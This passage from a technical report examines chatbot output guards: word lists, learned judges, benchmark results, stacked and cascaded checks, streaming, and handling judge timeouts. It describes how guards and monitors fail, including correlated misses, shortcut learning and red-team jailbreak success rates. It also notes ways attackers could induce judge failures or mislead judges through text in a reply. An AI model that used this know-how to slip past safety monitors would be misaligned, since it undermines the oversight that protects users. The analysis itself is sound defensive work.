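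When a key may have leaked, the operator can rotate it, which means issuing a new key and cancelling the old one. This makes every earlier fragment useless and restores the full 80 bits. Rotating a key unnecessarily usually causes less trouble than blocking a good answer, so an operator can do it on weaker evidence. Rotation is also sensible after a key passes through a log, even one with automatic masking. Microsoft (2023) acknowledged that the patterns its build tools used to mask keys were not comprehensive. Rotation doesn't work for a birth date or a diagnosis, which nobody can replace.

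## Which harms need a learned judge, and how reliable are such judges?

An operator can at least specify a key, memo or diagnosis that must stay secret, but many harmful outputs have no original to compare with. For example, nobody can list every way a chatbot might talk somebody out of seeing a doctor, so a guard against such outputs has to estimate what the text means.

### Harms with no fixed wording

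Each of these harms has a harmless counterpart with much the same vocabulary:

| Harm | Harmless counterpart | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous technical help | A safety lesson about the same chemicals | Whether the text gives usable steps |
| Encouragement of self-harm | A message urging someone to call a crisis line | Which way it pushes the reader |
| Harassment or hate without slurs | Dialogue in a novel about bullying | Who the target is, and whether the writer endorses the view |
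| Manipulation | Frank advice about a hard decision | Whether it pressures or isolates the reader |
| Defamation | An accurate report of a conviction | Whether the accusation is true |
| Unsafe medical or legal advice | The same advice to another patient, or in another country | Whether it is right for this reader |

Two invented pairs show how little the wording needs to change. In the first, a patient asks a chatbot about a prescription:

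- "If you feel better, stop taking the tablets. You don't need to ask your doctor."
- "If you feel better, don't stop taking the tablets. You need to ask your doctor."

In the second, a user is wondering whether to move some savings into a scheme the chatbot has recommended:

- "Decide now, before you talk to your sister."
- "Talk to your sister now, before you decide."

The two replies in the first pair use exactly the same words, and so do the two sentences in the second. A list of banned words will therefore flag both members of a pair or neither. Banning the phrase "stop taking the tablets" doesn't help, because both replies contain it. An engineer could add an exception for "don't stop", but the rule would still miss "There's no reason to carry on with the tablets".

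### What word lists get wrong

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, the June 2026 audit of filters and guard models, found both false positives and false negatives when it tested them on sentences from ordinary web pages. Two of the four filters were word lists, one of slurs and one of sexual vocabulary, and the other two were older toxicity classifiers. The three guard models were Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, which academic researchers built.

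Each guard model classified between 1.5% and 4.2% of the 257,210 sentences that no filter flagged as unsafe. One such unsafe sentence advertised cannabis sweets and contained no slur or sexual term. Many of the filters' other misses were outside what the lists were meant to cover. Copyright and privacy accounted for 69% of Llama Guard's unsafe classifications among the unflagged sentences.

The lists also flag harmless text about particular groups of people, and here the guard models had much the same problem. These are the shares of sentences flagged, by the group mentioned:

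| | Men | Women | Cisgender people | Transgender people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual-vocabulary list | 47.3% | 61.4% | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 19.4% | 30.1% | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 31.3% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 42.1% | 56.5% | 43.6% | 68.3% |

By contrast, the slur list flagged a smaller share of the sentences about transgender people (3.5%) than of those about cisgender people (5.7%), because it lacks the relevant vocabulary.

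All these rates are far higher than they would be on ordinary text, because the audit calculated them only on sentences that at least one filter had flagged. The gaps between groups could also come partly from the sentences' subject matter rather than from prejudice. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of the sentences mentioning Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for other regions, but the sexual-vocabulary list flagged 99.3% of the same Central American sentences, so many of them may have come from pornographic sites. The audit didn't test the filters on otherwise identical sentences that named different groups, which would have separated the effect of prejudice from that of subject matter.

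Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guard models flagged. The students were deciding whether to remove text from a training collection, and the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so these figures aren't false-positive rates for a chatbot's guard. Still, they don't suggest that replacing a word list with a learned judge fixes over-blocking.

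### How people build judges

Guard classifiers need many labelled examples. Alibaba trained Qwen3Guard on 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses, according to *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that compares 18 guard models.

People can't label that much text cheaply, so language models now do much of the labelling. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model from the AI company Reflection. A jury of language models labelled 60,361 training records, and a larger classifier supplied probabilities for another 106,978. The finished model reads a conversation once and returns 14 scores, one for each category of harm, without writing any text. The jury agreed with the majority of three human annotators on only 83% of responses, and a classifier trained on such labels can learn the jury's mistakes.

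In January 2025, Anthropic published a method that starts from written lists of topics. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, call the lists a constitution. For chemical weapons, one list named harmful topics, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and the other named harmless neighbours, such as high-school chemistry and common medicines. The training then went roughly as follows:

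1. A language model wrote requests covering every topic on both lists.
2. It wrote harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. Software translated, paraphrased and otherwise disguised the examples, so that the classifier met the same meaning in many forms.
4. The team added ordinary harmless conversations and trained the classifiers on everything.

The list of harmless topics is meant to limit needless refusals. To cover a new danger, Anthropic could edit the lists and generate new examples.

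The output classifier predicted at every token whether the complete response would be harmful. Training compared each prediction with the label for the whole response. In one version, the score could only rise as the response went on, because a decision to cut off a response can't be reversed.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarded by classifiers. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got it to answer all ten forbidden test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, but it refused far too many harmless requests. An improved version, which was not the one used in that test, stopped over 95% of automated attacks, compared with 14% without the classifiers. It refused only 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic than an unguarded model and needed 23.7% more computation. The output classifier judged each response without the request. *Constitutional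 Classifiers++* addressed this weakness by giving the classifier the conversation.

### Can a judge follow a written policy?

A judge that reads a written policy, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, is useful only if it applies the policy correctly. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested this on 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots, in ten areas including privacy, defamation and specialised advice. Each conversation came with three policies. The first had separate rules, the second added exceptions and conditions, and the third restated everything in an invented legal framework, so that a judge couldn't fall back on what it already knew. The judge had to name every rule the chatbot had broken:

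| Judge | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

These scores are the shares of conversations with an entirely correct list, so they understate the judges' accuracy on individual rules. The policies averaged 16, 29 and 33 rules. A judge that got each rule right 96% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 16 right in 52% of conversations and all 29 right in 31%, close to GPT-5.5's scores. With 33 rules it would score 26%, about twice what GPT-5.5 scored, so the number of rules alone doesn't explain GPT-5.5's difficulty with the invented framework.

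The small guard model almost never handled exceptions correctly when it received the whole policy, but it did about as well as GPT-5.5 when it received one rule at a time with the relevant context. An operator with a long policy could therefore get better results from a small model by splitting the policy up, though this means running the model many times for each reply.

GPT-5.5 also declined to judge 7.9% of the cases, which Zhang and colleagues left out of its score. An operator has to decide in advance whether a guard should block a reply when the judge gives no verdict. Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the benchmark, since language models wrote its conversations and policies and chose its answers by vote, though human experts agreed with over 90% of the answers they checked.

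### Which categories are weakest?

The leading judges perform similarly on clear-cut cases. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared specialised guards with general language models on 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless responses, excluding borderline material. The top five caught between 94.3% and 96.1% of the harmful responses. Four of them wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of the harmless ones, but the fifth, a small Mistral model, flagged 6.9%.

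One of those five was Qwen3Guard, which caught 95.8% with no false alarms. On Reflection's own test, which includes grey areas, the same model caught only 66.3% of harmful responses, even when the threshold allowed it to flag 5% of the harmless ones. Ovalle and colleagues held every model to that 5% limit and broke the results down by category. These are eight of the 14:

| Category | Harmful responses in the test | Caught by Iris Content Guard | Caught by the best other model |
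|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety (non-sexual) | 79 | 94.9% | 43.0% |
| Self-harm | 74 | 93.2% | 51.4% |
| Biological weapons | 97 | 87.6% | 53.6% |
| Grooming and coercive control | 95 | 89.5% | 54.7% |
| Violence | 58 | 86.2% | 72.4% |
| Chemical weapons | 120 | 91.7% | 80.0% |
| Hate and harassment | 59 | 94.9% | 81.4% |
| Sexual content | 52 | 98.1% | 96.2% |

The best other model differs from row to row, so no single model achieved all the scores in the last column. The weak categories include self-harm and grooming, where harmful text may sound kind and a missed response could do serious damage.

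Reflection wrote the policy, trained its model on it and built the test. The other models had the policy only in their prompts, except Qwen3Guard, which did not have it at all. The 5% limit also puts language models that reason before answering at a disadvantage, because nearly all their scores are close to 0 or 1 and a slightly stricter threshold discards many correct verdicts. One of them, GLM-5.3-Flash, caught 48.3% of harmful responses at the 5% limit and 87.0% at 10%. A low figure in the last column may therefore mean that a model ranks borderline cases badly rather than that it fails to detect the harm.

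Another large study puts the weak spot elsewhere. For a benchmark called GuardZoo, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, combined nine datasets into 32,460 samples and relabelled them under 15 categories of harm. The samples include requests, conversations and records of agents' actions. The team then trained small classifiers to specialise in five groups of categories and measured how well each could name the right one:

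| Group | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Agent safety | 94% |
| Cyberattacks, copyright and sensitive information | 84% |
| Non-violent misconduct | 82% |
| Physical harm, self-harm and abuse | 79% |
| Hate, politics, misinformation and sexual content | 71% |

A much larger model trained on everything also scored lowest on the last group, at 74%. That group includes hate and sexual content, which were among the rival models' best categories in Reflection's test. The two studies measured different things, since Reflection counted a harmful response as caught even if the model chose the wrong category. A hateful political rant may be easy to recognize as objectionable, but it may be hard to say which rule it breaks. More than a third of GuardZoo's harmful samples broke more than one rule.

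Differences between datasets mattered more than differences between categories. After training on seven of GuardZoo's nine sources, Qwen3Guard scored 91% at separating safe from unsafe on new samples from those seven, but only 37% on samples from the other two. Llama Guard 3 fell from 90% to 66%. Mo and colleagues' system, which sends each conversation to the relevant specialists, also reached only 66% on the unfamiliar sources, and an operator's own traffic is unfamiliar too.

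Judges can also be less reliable in some languages. *SalamahBench* (2026), a test of safety in Arabic, found that Llama Guard 4 caught only 12.1% of unsafe responses about sex-related crimes. Its accuracy in that category was 73.3%, barely above the 72.5% it would have scored by calling every response safe. Qwen3Guard caught 89.0% of unsafe responses overall and more than 80% in each category, although the samples were small enough that its true rate for some categories, including defamation, could be around 70%.

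### Do judges read the meaning or the wording?

Probes can score well on tests without having learned much about harm. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied probes that detect harmful requests rather than harmful outputs. The researchers trained probes on seven open models, using one collection of harmful questions and one of ordinary instructions for each probe. The probes were at least 98% accurate on new examples from the same collections, but they caught only between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two unfamiliar collections.

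To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers replaced the harmful part of each request and kept the phrasing, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o reworded them, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%, so the probes had evidently been reacting to the phrasing. They also reacted to individual words, raising false alarms on 40% to 80% of questions such as how to "kill" a Python process.

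A classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored 84% to 100% on the familiar collections, close to the probes. Since counting words is enough to pass those tests, high scores on them don't show whether the probes did more than that. The probes' training was also narrow, which makes such shortcuts more likely. Training on matched pairs, as Schwarz did, removes this shortcut. The newer probes for Gemini had more varied training, so these figures don't apply to them.

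Large language models make a subtler version of the mistake. One SafePyramid policy barred a chatbot from suggesting that an AI could qualify as a co-author because of how much text it had written. The chatbot said that some people might argue for this, but that most academic guidelines rule it out. GPT-5.5 flagged the reply because it matched the words, even though the chatbot had attributed the view to others. In 54% of the sampled errors on rules that the conversation clearly settled, the model similarly picked out the relevant words but didn't check whether the rule applied.

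GPT-5.5 also made errors by ignoring qualifiers. Another rule banned exact deadlines for deleting biometric data, and GPT-5.5 applied it to a chatbot that had said to delete the data "after the event, perhaps". A keyword search would make the same error.

A judge's accuracy can depend on which model wrote the text. In the first run of BELLS-O, a small Mistral model detected about 97% of harmful requests, well ahead of every other judge. Waibl and colleagues doubted this result because a version of another Mistral model had written some of the requests. When a model from a different family paraphrased those requests, the small model's score fell to 94%, while no other judge's score changed much. The researchers concluded that the small model had been detecting traces of the other Mistral model's style.

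Some guards also judge the request when they should judge the reply. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that when WildGuard and several similar models judged a response, their verdicts changed with the prompt in about 30% of cases. The prompt should sometimes affect the verdict, as with the spherical bomb, but blocking a polite refusal because the question was alarming is a mistake. The study also found that some guards' scores jump when a short unsafe-looking fragment appears.

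A guard that relies on obvious wording is particularly unhelpful as a second line of defence. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found that, in every category of harm, four guards taken together flagged a larger share of the harmful requests a model refused than of those it answered.

### Whose definition of harm?

Judges give different verdicts partly because their developers disagree about what to block. The audit of web sentences measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.60 between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, but only 0.34 and 0.30 between Llama Guard and those two. Llama Guard's categories come from Meta's usage policy, which covers copyright and privacy. Qwen3Guard has a category for politically sensitive topics, which accounted for 23% of its unsafe verdicts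 on the sentences that no filter had flagged. A newspaper that used Qwen3Guard without checking its categories could end up with a chatbot that can't discuss elections. Google's ShieldGemma has only four categories, none for privacy or defamation.

General-purpose models also disagree with each other. GuardZoo used three, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, to label every sample. All three agreed on both the verdict and the categories for only 62% of the samples, and people had to settle the other 12,327.

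Benchmarks also have their own definitions of harm. Reflection used two language models to check ten public benchmarks against its policy, and both models disagreed with the published label on about 16% of items. Nearly nine in ten of the disputed responses were labeled harmful by the benchmark but allowed by Reflection's policy. A judge that correctly applies its operator's policy could therefore score lower on such a benchmark.

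### Facts that aren't in the text

A judge can't tell from a definition of harm whether "K7QF9M2X" is a discount code or the key to a customer's account. The guard can be sure only if it has the real values or their hashes, as with the access codes that Feng and Stiller studied.

Defamation raises the same difficulty with truth. "The councillor pleaded guilty to fraud in March" could be a fair report or a damaging falsehood, and the wording is the same either way. A language model may recognise a famous falsehood because its training data covers many public facts, but it has no information about a court case that took place after its training or never reached the news. Most guards aren't designed to check facts. Waibl and colleagues didn't check whether the claims in their harmful responses were accurate, reasoning that a guard's job is to classify intent and type of content. A high score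 on their test is therefore weak evidence that a judge would detect a wrong dose in otherwise sensible medical advice.

A guard could look up the court record or an airline's refund policy, but for many claims nobody keeps a record.

True advice can also be wrong for the person who receives it. "Yes, you can take ibuprofen for the headache" suits most adults but could harm somebody with a stomach ulcer. A judge that reads the conversation might catch the mistake if the user mentioned the ulcer earlier, but not if the ulcer appears only in a medical record the judge can't access. Answers to legal questions also depend on the user's situation. SafePyramid includes a scenario about whether a clinic may release a teenager's test results to the parents, and the answer varies with where they live.

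Operators often work around this by writing a rule about something the judge can see. Several of SafePyramid's rules require a chatbot to say that it is giving general information, or to refer the user to a professional. A judge can check for that without knowing any medicine or law. But the check establishes only that the reply contains the disclaimer or referral, so a reply that gives a wrong dose can still pass.

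## How should pattern checks and learned judges be combined?

One reply can contain another customer's phone number, a false promise of a refund and an insult, and no single check detects all three. A guard therefore needs several checks, and rules for what to do when their results conflict.

Two checks can share the work in three ways. Either one can block an output by itself. A pattern can propose that an output is harmful and a judge confirm it, so that the guard acts only if both object. Or a cheap judge can settle the clear cases and send the uncertain ones to a dearer judge. The right choice depends on the class of harm:

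| Class of harm | Arrangement | Which check decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Known strings | An exact match blocks by itself | The pattern |
| 2. Fixed formats | A distinctive format blocks by itself, unless the string is a listed placeholder | The pattern |
| 3. Formats whose meaning depends on context | A pattern proposes and a judge confirms | The judge |
| 4. Known content that can return in other words | A fingerprint or a judge can block | Either |
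| 5. Harm that lies in the meaning | A cheap judge, then a dearer one | The judges |
| 6. Harm that depends on outside facts | A lookup, sometimes after a judge has found the claim to look up | The lookup |

A complete guard lets the check in any of these rows block an output on its own, because a search for card numbers can't confirm or rule out bullying. The operator has to choose how to combine checks only where two of them look for the same harm.

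### What each arrangement does to the errors

Suppose that two checks miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the harmful outputs and wrongly flag shares *f*₁ and *f*₂ of the harmless ones. If they make their mistakes independently, the combined rates are:

| | Harmful outputs missed | Harmless outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Either can block | *m*₁*m*₂ | 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂) |
| Both must object | 1 − (1 − *m*₁)(1 − *m*₂) | *f*₁*f*₂ |

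Letting either check block multiplies the miss rates and roughly adds the false-positive rates. Requiring both to object does the opposite.

A cascade of two judges needs two thresholds. The first judge, which is cheaper to run, allows outputs that score below the lower threshold, blocks those above the upper one and sends the rest to the second judge. If the first judge wrongly allows a share *a* of the harmful outputs and sends on a share *u*, the cascade misses a share *a* + *um*₂ of them, where *m*₂ is the second judge's miss rate. If it wrongly blocks a share *b* of the harmless outputs and sends on a share *v*, the cascade wrongly flags a share *b* + *vf*₂ of them, where *f*₂ is the second judge's false positive rate. The operator should measure *m*₂ and *f*₂ on the outputs the first judge sends on, because these are probably harder to classify than average.

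If the cheaper judge costs *c*₁ per output and passes a share *d* of all outputs to the other judge, which costs *c*₂, the average cost is *c*₁ + *dc*₂.

### A day with a million outputs

Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000,000 replies in a day and 100 of them leak personal data. A pattern with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.5% catches 90 leaks and raises about 5,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in 50 of its alarms is correct.

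A judge now reads only the 5,090 flagged replies. On those, it has 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 2%, so it confirms about 85 leaks and 100 false alarms. The table compares this with running the same judge on every reply:

| | Leaks caught | False alarms | Precision | Replies the judge reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern alone | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% | None |
| Pattern proposes, judge confirms | 85.5 | 100 | 46% | 5,090 |
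| Judge alone | 95 | 20,000 | 0.5% | 1,000,000 |
| Either can block | 99.5 | 24,900 | 0.4% | About 995,000 |

Having the judge confirm each pattern match removes 98% of the false alarms, but it also dismisses four or five real leaks a day. It can't recover any of the ten leaks that the pattern missed, because the judge checks only the outputs that the pattern flagged.

Running the judge on every reply would catch nearly all of those ten leaks but raise about 20,000 more false alarms. That estimate is probably too high, because most replies look nothing like a leak and the judge should make fewer mistakes on them. The operator can also require a higher score before the judge blocks a reply that no pattern has flagged. If the stricter judge caught six of the ten leaks and wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, the guard would catch about 91 leaks in total and raise about 200 false alarms,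 a precision of 31%.

Finding each of those six extra leaks would take about 166,000 judge calls. That is hard to justify if the operator is paying for a large language model judge only to find leaks. But many operators already need a judge on every reply to catch harassment or encouragement of self-harm, and asking the same judge about leaks costs much less than running a separate one.

### When both checks miss the same outputs

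The figure of 99.5 leaks assumes that the pattern and the judge fail independently. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact miss rate when two checks read the same text and either can block:

*m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two checks' misses, which is zero if the misses are independent and positive if the checks tend to miss the same outputs. In the example, the pattern misses 10% of leaks and the judge misses 5%. Raising the correlation from zero to 0.43 increases the number of leaks that get past both checks from one every two days to about three every day.

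Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured these overlaps on 560 dangerous agent actions, using AgentTrust's rules and several language-model judges:

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Claude Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Combining the rules with the judge gave results close to what would be expected if their errors were independent, but adding a second judge to the first removed only about half of the misses. When Yang also counted referrals to a person as misses, the median correlation was 0.43 between two judges and 0.01 between the rules and a judge. Choosing judges from different companies barely helped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models share mistakes, especially accurate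 models and those from the same developer. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) states that layers that fail for the same reasons "give little more than one".

This is a good argument for pairing a pattern with a judge, with some caveats. Too few actions got past both the rules and a judge for Yang to establish that their errors are independent. The test also included no attacks adapted to the checks. Every check missed most cases in another research team's set of risky commands, and there the overlap between the rules' misses and the judges' misses was about midway between the level expected if they were independent and the maximum possible.

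Independent errors also help little if one check is weak. AgentTrust's rules missed about half of the dangerous actions on unfamiliar tasks, so even if their errors were independent of the judge's, they would let through about half of what the judge missed. Adding rules doesn't necessarily help. An extra set of cloud rules reduced the rules' overall miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but groups of three judges already caught every additional case it caught. New rules are therefore more useful when they target the judge's misses.

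A pattern check and a learned judge can miss the same harmful output if both receive the same flawed input. If software cuts every reply off after 1,000 characters, both will miss a key at character 1,200. Both could also miss a key encoded in base64 if the software doesn't decode it first.

When both checks must object, correlated misses reduce the loss of recall, because the judge misses fewer of the leaks that the pattern caught. But correlated false alarms can sharply reduce precision. If the judge also mistakes placeholder keys for real ones, it might confirm 40% of the pattern's false alarms instead of 2%. The guard would then raise 2,000 false alarms a day, and its precision would fall from 46% to 4%.

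Adding up separately measured error rates can also underestimate false alarms. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that this method predicted a false-refusal rate of 60% for a stack of seven jailbreak defences, but the assembled stack's rate was 83%.

### Who may overrule whom

A check's result should be final only on a question the check can settle. A match on a known, distinctive secret should be final. If the secret is a random 16-character key, a match settles whether the reply contains it, because accidental matches almost never happen. If a judge with 95% recall could overrule such matches, it would release one real leak in 20 and prevent practically no false alarms. Text in the reply can also mislead a judge, for example by claiming that the key is an expired sample, but such a claim has no effect on a string comparison.

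A match on an ambiguous format shouldn't be treated as final. In the one-day worked example, 98% of the pattern's alarms were false, so blocking every match would stop about 5,000 harmless replies. The learned judge should be able to dismiss an alarm, but only the one it was asked to review. If a reply contains both a parcel tracking number and the company's database password, dismissing the alarm on the tracking number must not let the password through.

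A learned judge's flag should stand even when no pattern matches, because a reply without any card numbers can still encourage self-harm. If a pattern check searches for a known secret that is also an ordinary word, such as the password "Liverpool", the operator should replace the password rather than use a judge to interpret every mention of the city.

Wahi (2026) argues in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* that "a mechanical rejection overrides an LLM approval, never the reverse". The paper is about prompt optimisation, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites the instructions given to another. Software checks each proposed change for faults such as too many edits or a broken output format, and then an LLM judge reviews it. The system applies a change only if it passes both, and reverses it if performance falls.

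Over about 50 rounds, the mechanical checks and the performance tests stopped 13 changes. The judge had approved at least six of them, including one that reduced a test score from 88.9% to 33.3%. Those six passed the checks on the text and failed only when the system measured the results, so they are stronger evidence against trusting the judge's approval than for pattern matching.

The rule suits prompt optimisation because a wrong rejection only means another attempt, whereas in a chatbot it leaves a customer without an answer. A limit of two edits is also unambiguous, unlike a search for nine-digit numbers. Wahi's argument therefore supports making matches on known secrets final, but it doesn't justify giving every regular expression a veto. AgentTrust's rules had a veto, so adding a judge removed none of their false alarms.

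Wahi also describes a problem that any mixed guard could have. The instructions to the model that proposed changes allowed up to four edits, but the software rejected more than two, so the model could follow its instructions exactly and still fail. Similarly, if a judge's policy lets a chatbot repeat a customer's own phone number but a pattern blocks all phone numbers, the guard will block replies the company wants to send. Whoever maintains the guard therefore has to update the policy and the patterns together.

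### Two cascades from January 2026

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* and Google DeepMind's study of probes for Gemini both use a judge that needs little compute to decide what to send to one that needs more. Anthropic's system is designed to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe scores every conversation as the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange. The final score is a weighted average of the two, with 55% of the weight on the probe, so neither score alone decides the outcome.

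Since a high probe score leads only to a second check, Anthropic could set the threshold low without refusing many harmless requests. On live traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares this design with three earlier ones:

| System | Computing cost, compared with the oldest | Live traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found |
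|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

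The formula for total compute accounts for most of the last saving. In the cascade of two classifiers, the small one used about a third as much compute as the larger one and passed about 10% of traffic to it. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, more than three-quarters of it on the small classifier. The probe uses almost no compute, so with 5.5% of traffic passed on, the total is about 0.055 units, an eighth as much.

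The evidence on protection is weaker. Testers found one serious weakness in the probe system in 198,000 attempts. At the rate found for the two-classifier cascade, they would have found about 1.7, so the result doesn't show that the probe system is safer. It does suggest that Anthropic reduced the computation needed without making protection much worse. The probe system also refused slightly more traffic than the two designs before it.

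The probe and the classifier seem to make different mistakes, even though both are learned judges. Their scores on attempted jailbreaks were less correlated than those of the two classifiers, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. This may be because a probe takes the protected model's activations as input, while a classifier takes the text.

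In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini, a probe allows requests with low scores, flags those with high scores, and defers the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When it deferred about 8% of requests, the cascade had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone. A probe and Flash together could outperform Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost.

Those error rates are weighted averages in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. Flash alone had an error rate of 2.04%, and the probe had 2.64%. The error bars were wide and mostly overlapped, so the ranking is uncertain. These results are for requests, and results for replies could differ.

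Beyond a certain point, sending more requests to Flash raised the error rate, presumably because Flash was overturning correct verdicts. A cascade also can't catch an attack that the first judge confidently allows. The probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, while Flash missed 21%. An operator worried about disguised attacks should therefore test how many of them reach the second judge.

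### Order and speed

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common order in production: regular expressions, then a classifier such as Llama Guard, then checks on business rules and format. Starting with the check that needs the least compute makes sense if a match ends the process. By the same reasoning, business rules that need little compute should come before the classifier. For example, if a refund instruction cites an order number that doesn't exist, the system can reject it without running the classifier.

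Checks that can each block a reply on their own can run at the same time, so the user waits only for the slowest. A judge that confirms pattern matches has to run after the pattern check, but it delays few people. If the judge in the worked day takes one second, the average delay across all replies is about five milliseconds, although 5,090 users wait the full second. Regular expressions, and even Presidio, are much faster than the judge.

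With streaming, the operator has to choose between delay and the risk of showing unsafe text. By default, OpenAI's guardrails library holds back the whole reply until every check is complete, according to OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*.

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise in which a guard checks each sentence while the chatbot writes the next one, and releases only sentences that pass. The user waits for the first sentence and should notice little delay after that. Across five benchmarks, the guard detected 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences. It also wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe replies at some point, which would be far too many for most chatbots.

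A judge that checks every sentence has more chances to be wrong than one that checks the whole reply once. If it wrongly flags one sentence in 1,000 and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 2% of 20-sentence replies. The threshold for flagging a sentence therefore has to be stricter than the one for flagging a whole reply.

A guard that checks every token must keep pace with the model. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) compares the guard's time per decision with the model's time per token. In its tests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 9.8 milliseconds per token and a 70-billion-parameter one took 99.2. A judge that needs 50 milliseconds could decide in time to stop the larger model's next token, but it would slow the smaller model to about a fifth of its normal speed.

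### Masking, rewriting or blocking

Masking a harmless number does less damage than blocking a useful reply, so masking needs less evidence. Suppose we rate the harm of a missed leak at 100, a wrongly masked number at 1 and a wrongly blocked reply at 20. If *p* is the probability that an alarm is correct, masking is worthwhile when 100*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above about 1%. Blocking is worthwhile when 100*p* is greater than 20(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 17%.

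In the one-day worked example, 1.8% of the pattern's alarms were correct, which is enough to justify masking the match but not blocking the reply. Of the alarms the judge confirmed, 46% were correct, which is enough to justify either action. An operator with these costs could mask every match immediately and block the whole reply only if the judge confirms the leak and the rest of the text reveals the same information.

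Masking works only when the harm is in a particular piece of text. Deleting a few words from a message that encourages self-harm may leave the encouragement intact, so the guard has to block or replace the message. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard for a family of Polish language models. The guard can have the model revise an unacceptable reply and then check the new version, but only when it holds back the whole reply. In streaming mode, the user may already have read the earlier sentences, so the guard stops the reply at the first violation and sends a refusal.

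The same guard replaces names, phone numbers and other personal details with labels such as "[PERSON]" before its other filters run. This keeps the details out of the later checks, which is useful if another company runs them. But a judge given only "[PERSON]" can't distinguish the customer's name from a stranger's. Labels such as "[THIS CUSTOMER]" and "[OTHER CUSTOMER]" would preserve that distinction without revealing the names.

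Kocoń and colleagues report that the whole guard was 94% accurate on 1,600 test items. But its classifier for verbal aggression caught only 68% of aggressive texts, and 64% of its alarms were correct, so it is better suited to triggering a revision than to blocking replies by itself.

### When the judge gives no verdict

A judge may time out, return text that the software can't read or decline to answer, as GPT-5.5 sometimes did on SafePyramid. If the guard releases the reply when the judge fails, an attacker can try to cause failures, for instance by making the model write a very long reply. If the guard blocks the reply, the user gets a refusal every time the judge fails. Suppose the judge times out on one call in 1,000 and the guard blocks those replies. If the judge reads all million replies, the guard would block about 1,000 harmless ones a day, ten times the number of false alarms left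 after confirmation. If the judge reads only the 5,090 replies that the pattern flagged, timeouts would block about five.

The guard's response should therefore depend on why it called the judge. If a pattern has found a possible phone number, the guard can mask it and release the rest. If nothing is suspicious and the likely harm is small, it can release the reply and check it later. It should hold a payment or a reply about self-harm until it has a verdict. If the user can't wait, it should send a prepared message, such as a crisis line's number.

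The software must record "no verdict" separately from "safe". In an early version of Wahi's system, a faulty rewrite deleted a judge's scoring instructions, and the judge stopped returning usable scores. The software silently entered 3 out of 5 each time. That score happened to be closer to the human average, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the faulty rewrite.

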